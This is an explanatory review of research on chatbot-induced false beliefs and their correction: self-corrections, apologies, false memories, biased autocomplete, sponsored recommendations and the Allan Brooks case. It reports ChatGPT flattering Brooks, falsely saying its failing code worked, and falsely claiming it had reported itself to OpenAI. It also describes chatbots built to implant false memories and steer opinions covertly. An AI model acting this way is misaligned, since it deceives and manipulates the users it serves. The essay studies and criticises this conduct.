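Sen and Lee think the correction works through the user's relationship with Drew. A user who has confided in Drew may see its admission of error as openness in return, and so consider the argument instead of dismissing it because it came from Drew. One participant who felt no such bond reported "the same feelings towards Drew as I have toward my pencil eraser".

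The correction could also have affected how close participants felt to Drew, since they answered the questions about closeness afterward. Someone who found Drew's correction convincing might have remembered the whole chat more warmly, which would produce a correlation only in the group that Drew corrected. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly giving some people a long personal chat before the error and others none.

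The statistical evidence is also weak. The difference between the correlations in Drew's group and Dr. Kerry's group was barely significant (*p* = .045). The same calculation for the webpage group gives a *p* of about .09, which is not significant.

Sen and Lee also report that four measures of the conversation and relationship together explained 82.5% of the variation in belief change among people whom Drew corrected. This is surprisingly high for a group of about 33, given that a correlation of 0.38 corresponds to only about 15%. The reported figures suggest that the regression had no intercept, the constant normally added to every prediction. Without one, software usually compares the predictions with a guess that nobody's belief changed. Guessing the average fall of 2.79 for everyone would explain about 75% of the variation by that measure. The four measures would explain roughly 30%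 if their predictions were compared with the group's average, as is usual.

### Will people take a correction from an AI?

Corrections seem to work even when people know an AI wrote them. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, showed 3,978 people fact-checks labelled as human or AI-assisted. People who knew about the AI still got better at telling true from false, even if they had no particular liking for it. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes a study in which AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, mainly among progressive users. Conservatives responded about equally to both.

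*Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections* (Tang, Burston and colleagues, 2025) tested a bot on a mock Reddit page. Parents who read a false claim about the vaccine and a correction from an account called "AI_checker" held more accurate beliefs than parents who had read nothing. The same correction from an ordinary user made no detectable difference. But only about half the parents could later say whether a bot or a person had made the correction, so the label may not explain the result. The benefit disappeared once another user raised a second false claim, even when someone corrected that claim too.

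People respond to how accurate they think an AI corrector is. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) told Americans that a fall in gun ownership had given Kentucky its lowest rate of violent crime in 50 years. Participants then read an automated fact-checker's correction that gun ownership had not changed. In the second of two studies, some of the 1,072 participants read that the fact-checker was 67% accurate, and others read that it was 97% accurate. The higher figure lowered belief in the claim by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

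Participants who favoured gun control held on to the claim more than those who opposed it, and more so when they thought the fact-checker was only 67% accurate. Amaddio and colleagues suggest that people used the fact-checker's errors as a reason to dismiss an unwelcome correction. The study had no uncorrected group, so it can compare a more credible fact-checker with a less credible one but can't show how much either one reduced belief in the claim.

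A chatbot that corrects itself gives the user a similar reason for doubt. This may not matter for a claim about spinach, since few people mind being wrong about that. But if the false claim had suited the user's politics, they could more easily dismiss the correction and keep believing the original claim.

### Saying sorry

Chatbots often apologise when they correct themselves. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people scenes in which a chatbot made a mistake, and asked them to choose between apologies. In one kind, the chatbot said only "I'm sorry" before giving the right answer. In another it explained the cause of the mistake, and in a third it expressed sympathy for the trouble the mistake might have caused.

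People generally preferred the explanation, for example when the chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking because it overlooked a time zone. They preferred sympathy when it suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving. In that case the explanation was bias in the training data, which some people took as an excuse. They had no clear preference when the chatbot invented a citation.

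These choices show which apologies people like, not which ones change beliefs. In Connor Desai and Reimers's fire experiments, explaining why a false report was made did not detectably weaken the report's influence. An explanation could still help users decide what to check. In the citation scene, the chatbot explained that it generated answers from patterns in its training data without verifying them, then offered another citation. The new citation was real, but a user who had understood the explanation would have looked it up.

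In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that chatbots can't really apologise. A full apology includes a commitment not to repeat the wrong, and they think a chatbot can produce the words but can't make the commitment. In one of their examples, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that one of its earlier answers had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" before it had any information about the mistake, and asked what the topic had been.

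More recent models also apologise without changing what they do. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) had pairs of copies of the same model play a game in which each player could cooperate with or exploit the other. Mistral Large 3 apologised after being exploited, but kept refusing to cooperate even when its partner cooperated. When GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited its partner, then apologised and offered compensation, both players cooperated in the next round. A game about cooperation can't show whether a chatbot will repeat a factual error, but these results are a reason to judge a chatbot by its later answers rather than its apology.

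### Friendly chatbots and their mistakes

Drew's friendliness may have made the original error more convincing. Sen and Lee gave everyone the same friendly chatbot, so they couldn't test this, but two other experiments varied a chatbot's style.

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, had 477 people try an AI health assistant that gave them false information. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Liao and Sundar found that people trusted the assistant more when it was more conversational, and that this style made them less likely to think of it as a machine without human judgement.

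Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. One version of the chatbot gave the answers plainly, while a warmer version added emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" Participants could search the web as much as they liked, yet they agreed with the warmer version's wrong answers more often than with the plain version's. Some people checked answers regardless of the question, while others trusted the chatbot.

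Liao and Sundar also tested ways of encouraging people to check. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some could click a button to see whether evidence supported the answer, and some had to click it before continuing. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked. They may already have been more sceptical, so making the button available to everyone might achieve less than this suggests.

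Sen and Lee recommend that designers use small talk to build a relationship that makes later corrections more effective. Even if their finding about closeness holds up, the same relationship could also make the chatbot's next mistake more convincing.

### How much trust should Drew keep?

Drew received higher ratings when it corrected itself, which Sen and Lee count as a success, but it was no more accurate in that group than in the others. It made the same kind of error in all three groups, and the researchers had decided in advance whether it would correct itself. One participant nevertheless concluded that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". The scripted correction was no evidence of that, so it may have removed a false belief about spinach or sleep while creating one about Drew.

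Suppose two chatbots each get 10 out of 100 health answers wrong, and one corrects 6 of them while the other corrects none. It makes sense to trust the first chatbot more, since it leaves its users with 4 errors instead of 10. But users see only the corrections, not the errors a chatbot missed, so one that corrects only 1 mistake in 10 can look just as honest when it makes that correction.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that the models it tested could retract their own wrong answers but seldom did. They tended not to retract a wrong answer that they internally represented as correct. A chatbot may also keep defending an error, as one did over three weeks of conversation with a user named Allan Brooks.

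In interviews and other qualitative evidence, people often describe something between trusting a chatbot completely and giving up on it. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, found that users who had met false answers adjusted their trust to the risks and stakes of the task. Someone who learned that Drew was wrong about spinach could sensibly keep asking it for dinner ideas while checking its health claims. Sen and Lee's general trustworthiness scale can't distinguish this selective trust from trusting Drew about everything.

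For most errors, the chatbot that made the mistake still seems the best one to correct it, because it can do so in the same conversation. It could also link to an independent source, so the user doesn't have to take its word a second time. Going by Liao and Sundar's results, the link would mainly help people who open it.

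## False memories and slanted suggestions: AI influence that users do not notice

When Drew took back its claim about spinach, users knew which belief to reconsider. Users have a harder time knowing this if they never noticed a claim, perhaps because it was assumed in a question or included in a suggested ending to their own sentence.

### Questions about a robbery

Police can distort a witness's memory by asking about something that didn't happen. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot would do this more effectively than a written survey. They showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery. A quarter of them then took a memory test without being questioned first. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One was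 about a security camera where the robbers had parked their car, although they had arrived on foot.

Some people answered the questions in a survey and others in a chat with a scripted "police chatbot". A third group talked to a chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on their answers, with instructions to back up the false details. When one person agreed about the camera, the chatbot praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. Another person wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, but later reported seeing one after the chatbot replied that their answer did not match its records and that few people had noticed the tattoo.

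The table shows how many of the five false details people accepted in the memory test, on average.

| How people were questioned | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The error rate in the generative chatbot group barely changed over the week, and Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from chatbots may be unusually stable. But errors in the unquestioned group nearly doubled, so the gap shrank from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points. Some of the increase in errors may have come from the first memory test, in which everyone answered questions about the false details, including the tattoo.

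Chan and colleagues also report that the generative chatbot roughly doubled people's confidence in their false memories. On a scale from 0 to 3, confidence averaged 1.02 in the chatbot group and 0.48 in the group that was not questioned. A week later, the averages were 1.12 and 0.68. However, any false memory scored at least 1, so an average below 1 must include zeros for people who had no false memories. The difference therefore partly reflects how many people had false memories, as well as how sure they were.

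The test did not measure memory and belief separately, so it's also unclear how many people could picture the tattoo and how many only believed the chatbot. The distinction matters for correcting false beliefs, because someone who only believed the chatbot can change their answer as soon as it retracts the claim.

Chan and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's agreement could make false memories especially resistant to correction, but they tested only whether the memories lasted. No published experiment appears to have tried to correct false memories that a chatbot created.

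### Remembering the wrong source

*Slip Through the Chat*, a follow-up by Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), used a subtler method. In the study, 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. Some then discussed it with a chatbot, some read an AI-written summary, and some did neither. Half of the chatbots and summaries mixed false details with points from the article. Everyone then said whether various points had appeared in the article.

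People who had talked to the misleading chatbot "remembered" the most false points and recognised the fewest true ones. The misleading summary had a weaker effect. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that it also increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, writes that the increase was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers tested people only once, straight after the conversation.

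These people thought they had read something in the article when the chatbot had told them it. If the chatbot later says "I got some details wrong", they have no reason to connect this with a detail they think they read in the article. It would be clearer to say "The article didn't mention a second drug trial. I added that."

Pictures can be even harder to retract than text because they contain no statement to withdraw. The MIT Media Lab describes an experiment in which people looked at images and later saw either the originals again or altered versions. Those who saw AI-generated videos based on AI-edited images had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the originals.

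Chatbots don't have to distort memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) found that mock witnesses remembered more in a later interview if they had first given a short account to a chatbot. The researchers designed it to collect what witnesses remembered, whereas the chatbots in the other two experiments were instructed to mislead.

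### Reversing a false memory

Psychologists have had some success undoing false memories they implanted themselves. In *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), 123 people read about four events from their childhood, supposedly all described by a relative. Three were real, but the researchers had invented the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping centre at age five. After two interviews, 14% said they remembered getting lost, and another 52% believed it had happened but didn't remember it.

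The interviewer then revealed that one event was fake and asked the participant to guess which. The interviewer went on to name the event, say that the research team had made it up, explain why, and describe how false memories form. Only 14% of participants still remembered or believed the event after this debriefing, and 12% did three days later. If nobody would have accepted the story without the researchers' help, the residual share was about 22% at first and 18% after three days. Some of what remained may not have been false, because the only two people who still both remembered and believed the event three days later seemed to think they had got lost on some other occasion.

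People stopped believing in the event faster than they stopped remembering it. Of the 13 people who still remembered it straight after the debriefing, 9 no longer believed it. People were more likely to keep memories they had rated as clear and easy to recall. One participant who still felt that the event was real said this was because "we've spent so much time talking about this memory". A chatbot that discusses and embellishes a false detail at length might have a similar effect.

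Greene and colleagues also describe an experiment by Oeberst and others in which interviewers did not at first reveal which memory was false. They only reminded people that a memory can come from a photograph or a family story, and explained how people reconstruct the past. Among people the interviewers had pressed hard to remember, the share reporting a false memory fell from 56% to 23%, but about 60% of this group still accepted that the event had happened. This general explanation made people doubt that they remembered the event, while Greene and colleagues' full debriefing mainly made people stop believing the event had happened.

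A short warning probably achieves less. Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, showed 309 people four videos of surveillance missions, followed by someone else's partly wrong account of the first mission. Some participants then read a warning that other people's accounts might contain details that did not match the event. The warning helped them reject false details in a recognition test, but not when they had to recall the mission themselves. The videos were similar and easy to confuse, and Smołka and Rubínová note that warnings have generally worked better for single events, especially when the warnings explain the deception.

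Earlier researchers found that people who were warned about an unreliable source rejected some true details because that source had mentioned them. A witness who learns only that the police chatbot was unreliable may therefore become less sure about things they really saw.

A good correction for the robbery video would name the car and the tattoo, say that the chatbot had introduced both, and explain how a question can alter a memory. But police investigating a real robbery may not know whether anyone had a tattoo. They could still check the chat record to see whether the witness or the chatbot mentioned a tattoo first. That would show which parts of the testimony to treat with caution, though it wouldn't establish what happened.

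### Finishing someone else's sentence

An AI system can also influence people through the text it suggests as they write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 2,582 people wrote short essays. Some used an assistant that suggested how to continue, which the researchers had instructed to favour one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of someone who was asked whether the death penalty should be illegal. After the person typed "In my view", the assistant offered to finish the sentence by arguing that executions are unconstitutional.

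*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools. On a five-point scale, those whose AI assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote without help. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and this influenced them less.

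In the second experiment, the researchers asked participants for their opinions weeks before the writing task. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People with a biased assistant moved from their earlier position towards the assistant's, while people without one did not.

Few of the people who used an assistant noticed its influence. About three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most disagreed that it had influenced their thinking.

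The second experiment also tested two remedies. Some people read a warning about the assistant's bias before they started, and others learned about the bias immediately after they finished. Neither remedy measurably reduced the shift. This suggests a residual share near 100%, although the experiment may have missed a small reduction. The researchers did not test whether the shift lasted for weeks or months.

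### Why disclosing the bias did not help

The assistant changed attitudes, which are not the same as false beliefs. "The death penalty should be illegal" is a moral and political judgement, so nobody can correct it the way a chatbot can correct a claim about iron in spinach. Some of the assistant's arguments may have been good, and a person who had never considered them could reasonably change their mind. The problem is that the assistant argued for only one side while appearing to help people express their own views.

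Success would therefore mean that people held the opinions they would have reached without the biased assistant. Researchers can estimate those opinions for a group by comparing it with people who wrote alone, but an individual has no such comparison. Someone who now rates their support at 3.5 and learns that the assistant was biased can't tell whether they would otherwise have said 3.1 or 3.5, and may well assume 3.5.

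The debriefing was also limited because it told people that the suggestions were biased but did not rebut particular arguments. By contrast, the second chatbot in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments answered each false claim and more than reversed the rise in belief. A comparable debriefing about the death penalty would have to go through the suggestions that the person saw and give the arguments on the other side. Until someone tests that, the result suggests that disclosure alone does not undo the shift, but it does not show that the shift is permanent.

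Writing may have made the assistant's views feel like the writer's own. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might have adjusted their opinions to match their essays, or worked out what they thought from what they had written. The suggestions might instead have made one side's arguments come to mind more easily. The experiments couldn't distinguish between these explanations, but each is a problem for a debriefing that mentions only the assistant. If people trust their essay as a record of what they think, learning that the software was biased gives them little reason to doubt the essay. Students in a study by Anderson and colleagues were similarly slow to give up a false finding about firefighters after writing their own explanations for it.

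People can defend a choice they never made. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, researchers secretly switched eyewitnesses' identifications to a different person, then asked them to explain to a judge why they had chosen that person. Some witnesses read a warning that procedural errors can occur, and others read a fuller one explaining the manipulation. The warnings helped people notice the change sooner, but did not increase the number who noticed it.

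Warnings about AI have worked elsewhere. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports three experiments in which people classified tissue samples as diseased or healthy. Some had help from an AI that made systematic errors, and later classified samples alone. A warning that stressed the risk of error made them less likely to pick up the AI's bias. The correct answer depended on whether a sample had more dark or light cells, so people could check the AI's suggestions by looking, whereas someone writing about the death penalty can't.

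### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied a choice with a small amount of money attached, rather than attitudes reported on a five-point scale. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used a search page, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them.

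After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, depending on the group. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion | Change in share keeping their book after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placed first in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (possibly chance) |
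| Placed first by a chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Recommended persuasively by a chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Recommended persuasively, with the intent hidden | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The accuracy scores are low mostly because people who noticed no promotion scored zero. Only 22% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did usually identified the right books.

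Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by their choices after the disclosure. But the drop is larger than it looks, because the percentages are shares of everyone in each group, and most people had already taken the dollar. If about 35% had kept their book, a fall of 5 points means roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. Many had also chosen books that weren't sponsored, so they had nothing to reconsider. If only people with sponsored books changed their minds, and they had been as likely as others to keep their books, nearly a quarter of those steered by the persuasive chatbot gave up their book.

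Keeping the book was often sensible anyway, since the catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the past two decades. A person who learns that a chatbot pushed a decent novel may still prefer the novel to a dollar. The researchers did not let people choose again from the catalogue, which would have been a better test of whether disclosure undid the steering.

Letting shoppers choose again might not have undone the chatbot's influence either, unless it also described the other books fairly. The chatbot rarely invented facts about the sponsored books. It was more likely to succeed when it raised doubts about the alternatives or described them briefly and flatly. Salvi and colleagues did not assign these tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused the difference. But if they did, there was often no false statement to retract. A shopper might remember that the sponsored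 thriller sounded exciting without realising that the chatbot had made another one sound dull.

People who saw warnings and "Sponsored" labels already knew that the chatbot would promote some books, yet as many of them changed their minds after the debriefing as in the other persuasion groups. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people understood from the labels that a book was sponsored but did not see the chatbot's arguments as advertising. The debriefing presented the exercise as a study of manipulation, which may have led them to see the arguments that way.

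### Finding what to correct

In each of these cases, the software's records contain information the user lacks. A writing app could store the suggestions it displayed, including those the writer ignored, and a shopping chatbot could compare its descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books. If a company found that its assistant had been biased, it could use these records to tell each user what the bias was.

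The chatbot might tell the shopper, "I recommended this thriller because it was sponsored. I called the other one slow, but I had no good reason to. Here are both publishers' descriptions." The shopper could then compare the books without having to remember how the chatbot had described them.

The essay writer is a harder case. An app could highlight the sentences that came from the assistant, but this would miss any influence on people who typed every word themselves. It could also show the strongest arguments that the assistant had left out and ask the writer to develop one. Anderson and colleagues proposed a similar exercise for false theories. If the exercise pushed too hard, it would replace one bias with another, so researchers would need to check that people's views moved back to those of people who wrote without help, and no further.

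Most of Williams-Ceci and colleagues' participants thought the assistant had not influenced them, so they might ignore a message offering to review its suggestions. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better alongside each biased suggestion, while people are still writing. A company could do that only if it already knew about the bias, and then it would do better to remove the suggestion.

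## Allan Brooks: a false belief built over three weeks of conversation

Most people who used the biased writing assistant didn't suspect it of influencing them, but Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter in Ontario, suspected that ChatGPT was misleading him. Over three weeks in May 2025, he asked it more than 50 times whether what it told him was real, and each time it reassured him. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reconstructs the case from his chat history. In about 300 hours of conversation, Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

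### From pi to codebreaking

On 6 May, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that after only 36 messages it told him "You've just pierced the veil." Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, and it answered "Not even remotely crazy." When he said he hadn't finished high school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either.

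Brooks and ChatGPT developed "chronoarithmics", a supposed theory in which numbers change over time. Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote programs meant to use the theory to break encryption. When the programs made little progress, ChatGPT falsely reported that they had worked. Brooks had no training in computer science and couldn't tell that the reports were false. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the formulas and programs for the newspaper, found that they mixed technical and looser meanings of the same words.

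ChatGPT urged Brooks to warn banks and governments, which would be in danger if the theory could break encryption. He wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and cryptography experts, but almost nobody replied. The silence was good evidence against the theory, but ChatGPT told him that people were silent because his findings were so serious, and that at least one security agency was probably watching him.

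Brooks came close to the truth on 13 May, when he asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop and the discovery existed only inside their conversation. ChatGPT told him he was "deep in the woods of something real". When his brother said he seemed manic, ChatGPT argued at length that his brother was wrong.

### Two questions to Gemini

Brooks consulted Google's chatbot, Gemini, twice. The first time, he asked it about his theories, and it replied that if they were viable, he would have a mind "almost unprecedented in human history". He told ChatGPT about this reply, and ChatGPT agreed.

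By 24 May, he had also written to dozens of researchers about a message from aliens that ChatGPT claimed to have decoded. He could understand why a famous astronomer would ignore him, but none of the junior researchers had answered either. Realising that his earlier prompts had been leading, he opened a new chat with Gemini and asked a hypothetical question. If someone had created a framework that let ChatGPT solve certain hard problems with historic efficiency, how likely was it to be wrong? Gemini put the chance of such a discovery at "extremely low (approaching 0%)" and said that the AI was more likely to be mirroring its user's excitement.

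Much of the difference between Gemini's answers probably arose because one question was about how important the theory would be if it worked, and the other was about whether it worked. Brooks was also more doubtful by the second attempt, so we can't tell from the transcript how much of the change in his view came from Gemini and how much from the experts' silence.

### ChatGPT's admission

Brooks took Gemini's verdict to ChatGPT, which at first kept defending the theory. For about half an hour, he copied each chatbot's messages to the other. ChatGPT then stopped defending it, apologised, and produced documents with names like "gaslighting log" about how it had misled him.

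ChatGPT's self-correction was detailed, but it came after an outside source had largely convinced Brooks that the theory was false. It may also have reflected the same agreeableness as before, since Brooks was now insisting that the theory was false.

What ChatGPT said next supports this reading. Brooks demanded that it report itself to OpenAI, and it told him that it had and that "Someone real is reviewing this". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the full transcript, knew that ChatGPT could not do this, and OpenAI confirmed it. So while taking back one false belief, ChatGPT gave Brooks another, that someone was helping him. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT repeatedly made false statements to Brooks. *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* (Wilkins) reports that even Adler began to doubt his own expertise as he read the conversation.

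Adler also applied OpenAI's safety tools to a part of the transcript containing more than 200 messages. Milton reports that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86% of its messages and flattered him by calling him unique in 91%. These figures describe one conversation that Adler selected, but they suggest that the reassurance was nearly constant and that OpenAI already had tools that could detect it.

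### What remained

Nobody measured Brooks's beliefs, but he appears to have given up the theory completely. The effects on his life were harder to reverse. He had told government agencies that he could break their codes and had called himself a security researcher on LinkedIn. His friends had believed in the discovery too. He had used a week of holiday and neglected his children, and his youngest son told him, "I hate pi." He worried that he had an undiagnosed mental illness and started seeing a therapist in July. At the end of 2025, he left his job to work for the Human Line, an organisation that supports people with similar experiences.

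In November 2025, Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The lawsuit alleges that they designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" and released GPT-4o without adequate safety testing. It claims that this damaged Brooks's finances, reputation and emotional health. OpenAI had not filed a defence when Milton's article appeared in March 2026. The company told Milton that the case was "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and promised to make ChatGPT better at recognising distress and guiding people towards real-world support. An OpenAI support agent had earlier written to Brooks that his experience showed "a critical failure in the safeguards".

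### A delusion or a mistake?

Experts disagree about whether Brooks was ill. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, read hundreds of pages of the chat and saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". She thought his cannabis use was significant, which he disputes. His therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

The distinction affects how a false belief can be corrected. The tenant with the leaking dishwasher changes their mind when they hear about the loose hose. A person with a delusion typically holds on to it despite evidence that would persuade most people, and may need treatment more than better arguments. *You're Not Crazy*, a case report on a woman who became psychotic while using a chatbot, records that her delusions resolved fully in hospital, where she took an antipsychotic and a sedative to help her sleep. University of Michigan Medical School's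 *AI and psychosis* explains that when two people share a delusion, it often ends only once one of them is away from the other's influence. That separation is harder to arrange when the other party is a chatbot on a phone.

Brooks seems to fall in between. He barely slept and thought that agents might be waiting outside his son's school, but he kept looking for evidence and accepted a clear answer the day he got one. Someone more firmly deluded might have decided that Gemini was part of the cover-up.

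His case shows that a widely used chatbot could fail the same simple request dozens of times, but not how often this happens or whether he would have had some kind of crisis that spring anyway. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis and that researchers have not yet established that chatbots cause it. Reporters also found Brooks because he posted about his experience on Reddit after he stopped believing the chatbot, which people who still believe theirs don't do.

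### Why asking again didn't help

When Brooks later asked for reality checks, ChatGPT's context included hundreds of pages describing the theory as real, most of which ChatGPT had written. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) explains that models adapt to patterns in this text and give it more weight as it accumulates, sometimes enough to override what they learned in training. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, compared chatbots to improvising actors, and advice to go to bed and call a friend would fit poorly in a scene about an earth-shattering discovery.

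An experiment with AI agents shows how hard it can be for a model to abandon a repeated claim. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), agents scheduled a meeting through shared message boards, where adversarial agents falsely claimed that one participant was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had accepted the claim and asked the agent again.

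| What the agent could read when asked again | False answers |
|---|---|
| The complete conversation | 58% |
| The conversation without its single most influential message | 50% |
| The conversation without the repeated false claims | 2% |
| The conversation without the same number of randomly chosen messages | 41% |

Removing the repeated claims also raised the share of correct answers from 18% to 80%. The agents could evidently work out the right answer, but usually not while the false one was repeated throughout the record. Deleting one message did little because the others still supported the false answer. The researchers removed text rather than adding a retraction, so the result isn't direct evidence that a retraction would fail. But a retraction leaves all the earlier repetitions in place, and Brooks's chat had thousands of messages.

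Training adds to the problem by encouraging sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people like replies that agree with them. Brooks's conversation began about a week after OpenAI said it had withdrawn an especially flattering version of GPT-4o, so sycophancy was not confined to that version.

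Each reassurance also affected Brooks. It repeated the claim, and repetition makes claims seem truer. It also looked like new evidence. Suppose a user thinks a theory is as likely to be true as false, and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to endorse it if it is true. The odds then double with every endorsement, and after *n* of them the user's confidence should be

$$P = \frac{2^n}{2^n + 1}$$

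Seven endorsements raise the user's confidence to 128/129, or just over 99%. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption behind it is wrong. If the chatbot would endorse the theory whether or not it was true, even fifty endorsements provide no evidence, and the user's confidence should still be 50%.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates this in more detail. The simulated users started at 50% confidence and updated their beliefs by the rules of probability over 100 rounds, without allowing for the chatbot's sycophancy. Some became at least 99% sure of a falsehood. This could happen even with a chatbot that made errors but wasn't sycophantic. A long conversation can therefore mislead a user who is neither gullible nor ill, though real people are not ideal reasoners.

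### What a fresh conversation adds

Gemini read a short description of an extraordinary claim and judged that claims like it are almost never true, without finding a flaw in the mathematics. ChatGPT could probably have reached the same judgment from that description alone. Gemini's advantage was that its context did not contain three weeks of text treating the theory as established.

In a rough test, the New York Times reporters gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from Brooks's chat and asked for the next reply. Wherever in the conversation they started, both models went along with the story much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks said he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. So moving to another company's chatbot is unlikely to help if the user pastes in the conversation.

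Brooks's first question to Gemini shows that a fresh context isn't enough, since a leading question can convey the same story without the transcript. A better check would describe the claim neutrally, perhaps as someone else's, and ask how likely it is to be wrong. Even a new chat may be influenced by old ones if the assistant remembers them.

A fresh chatbot also lacks useful information, such as the fact that the user has stopped sleeping or has asked the same question 50 times. A model that could read the whole history without accepting the false belief would be in a better position to correct it than Gemini was.

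### Newer models with a long history

Nicholls and colleagues, at the City University of New York and King's College London, tested whether any model could do this. A researcher played "Lee", an isolated and depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. The researchers then gave this history to five models, with nothing to show that a different model had written the chatbot's replies.

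Each model answered 12 worrying messages from Lee with no conversation history, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116 turns. It also answered a few messages that made sense only with the full history. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as challenging it or suggesting outside help.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
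|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Risk was already 1.65 with no history |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 at 50 turns, then 2.47 at 116 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 at 50 turns |

When Lee asked GPT-4o, which had the full conversation history, whether he was unwell, it told him that "we are on the right track". The two safer models used the same history as evidence that he needed help. They also took responsibility for earlier replies, which they treated as their own. GPT-5.2 told Lee that it "should have redirected much more firmly", and Claude said that it had failed him. Claude still made occasional mistakes, such as telling him that "Our resonance is real" while trying to stop him from recruiting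 followers.

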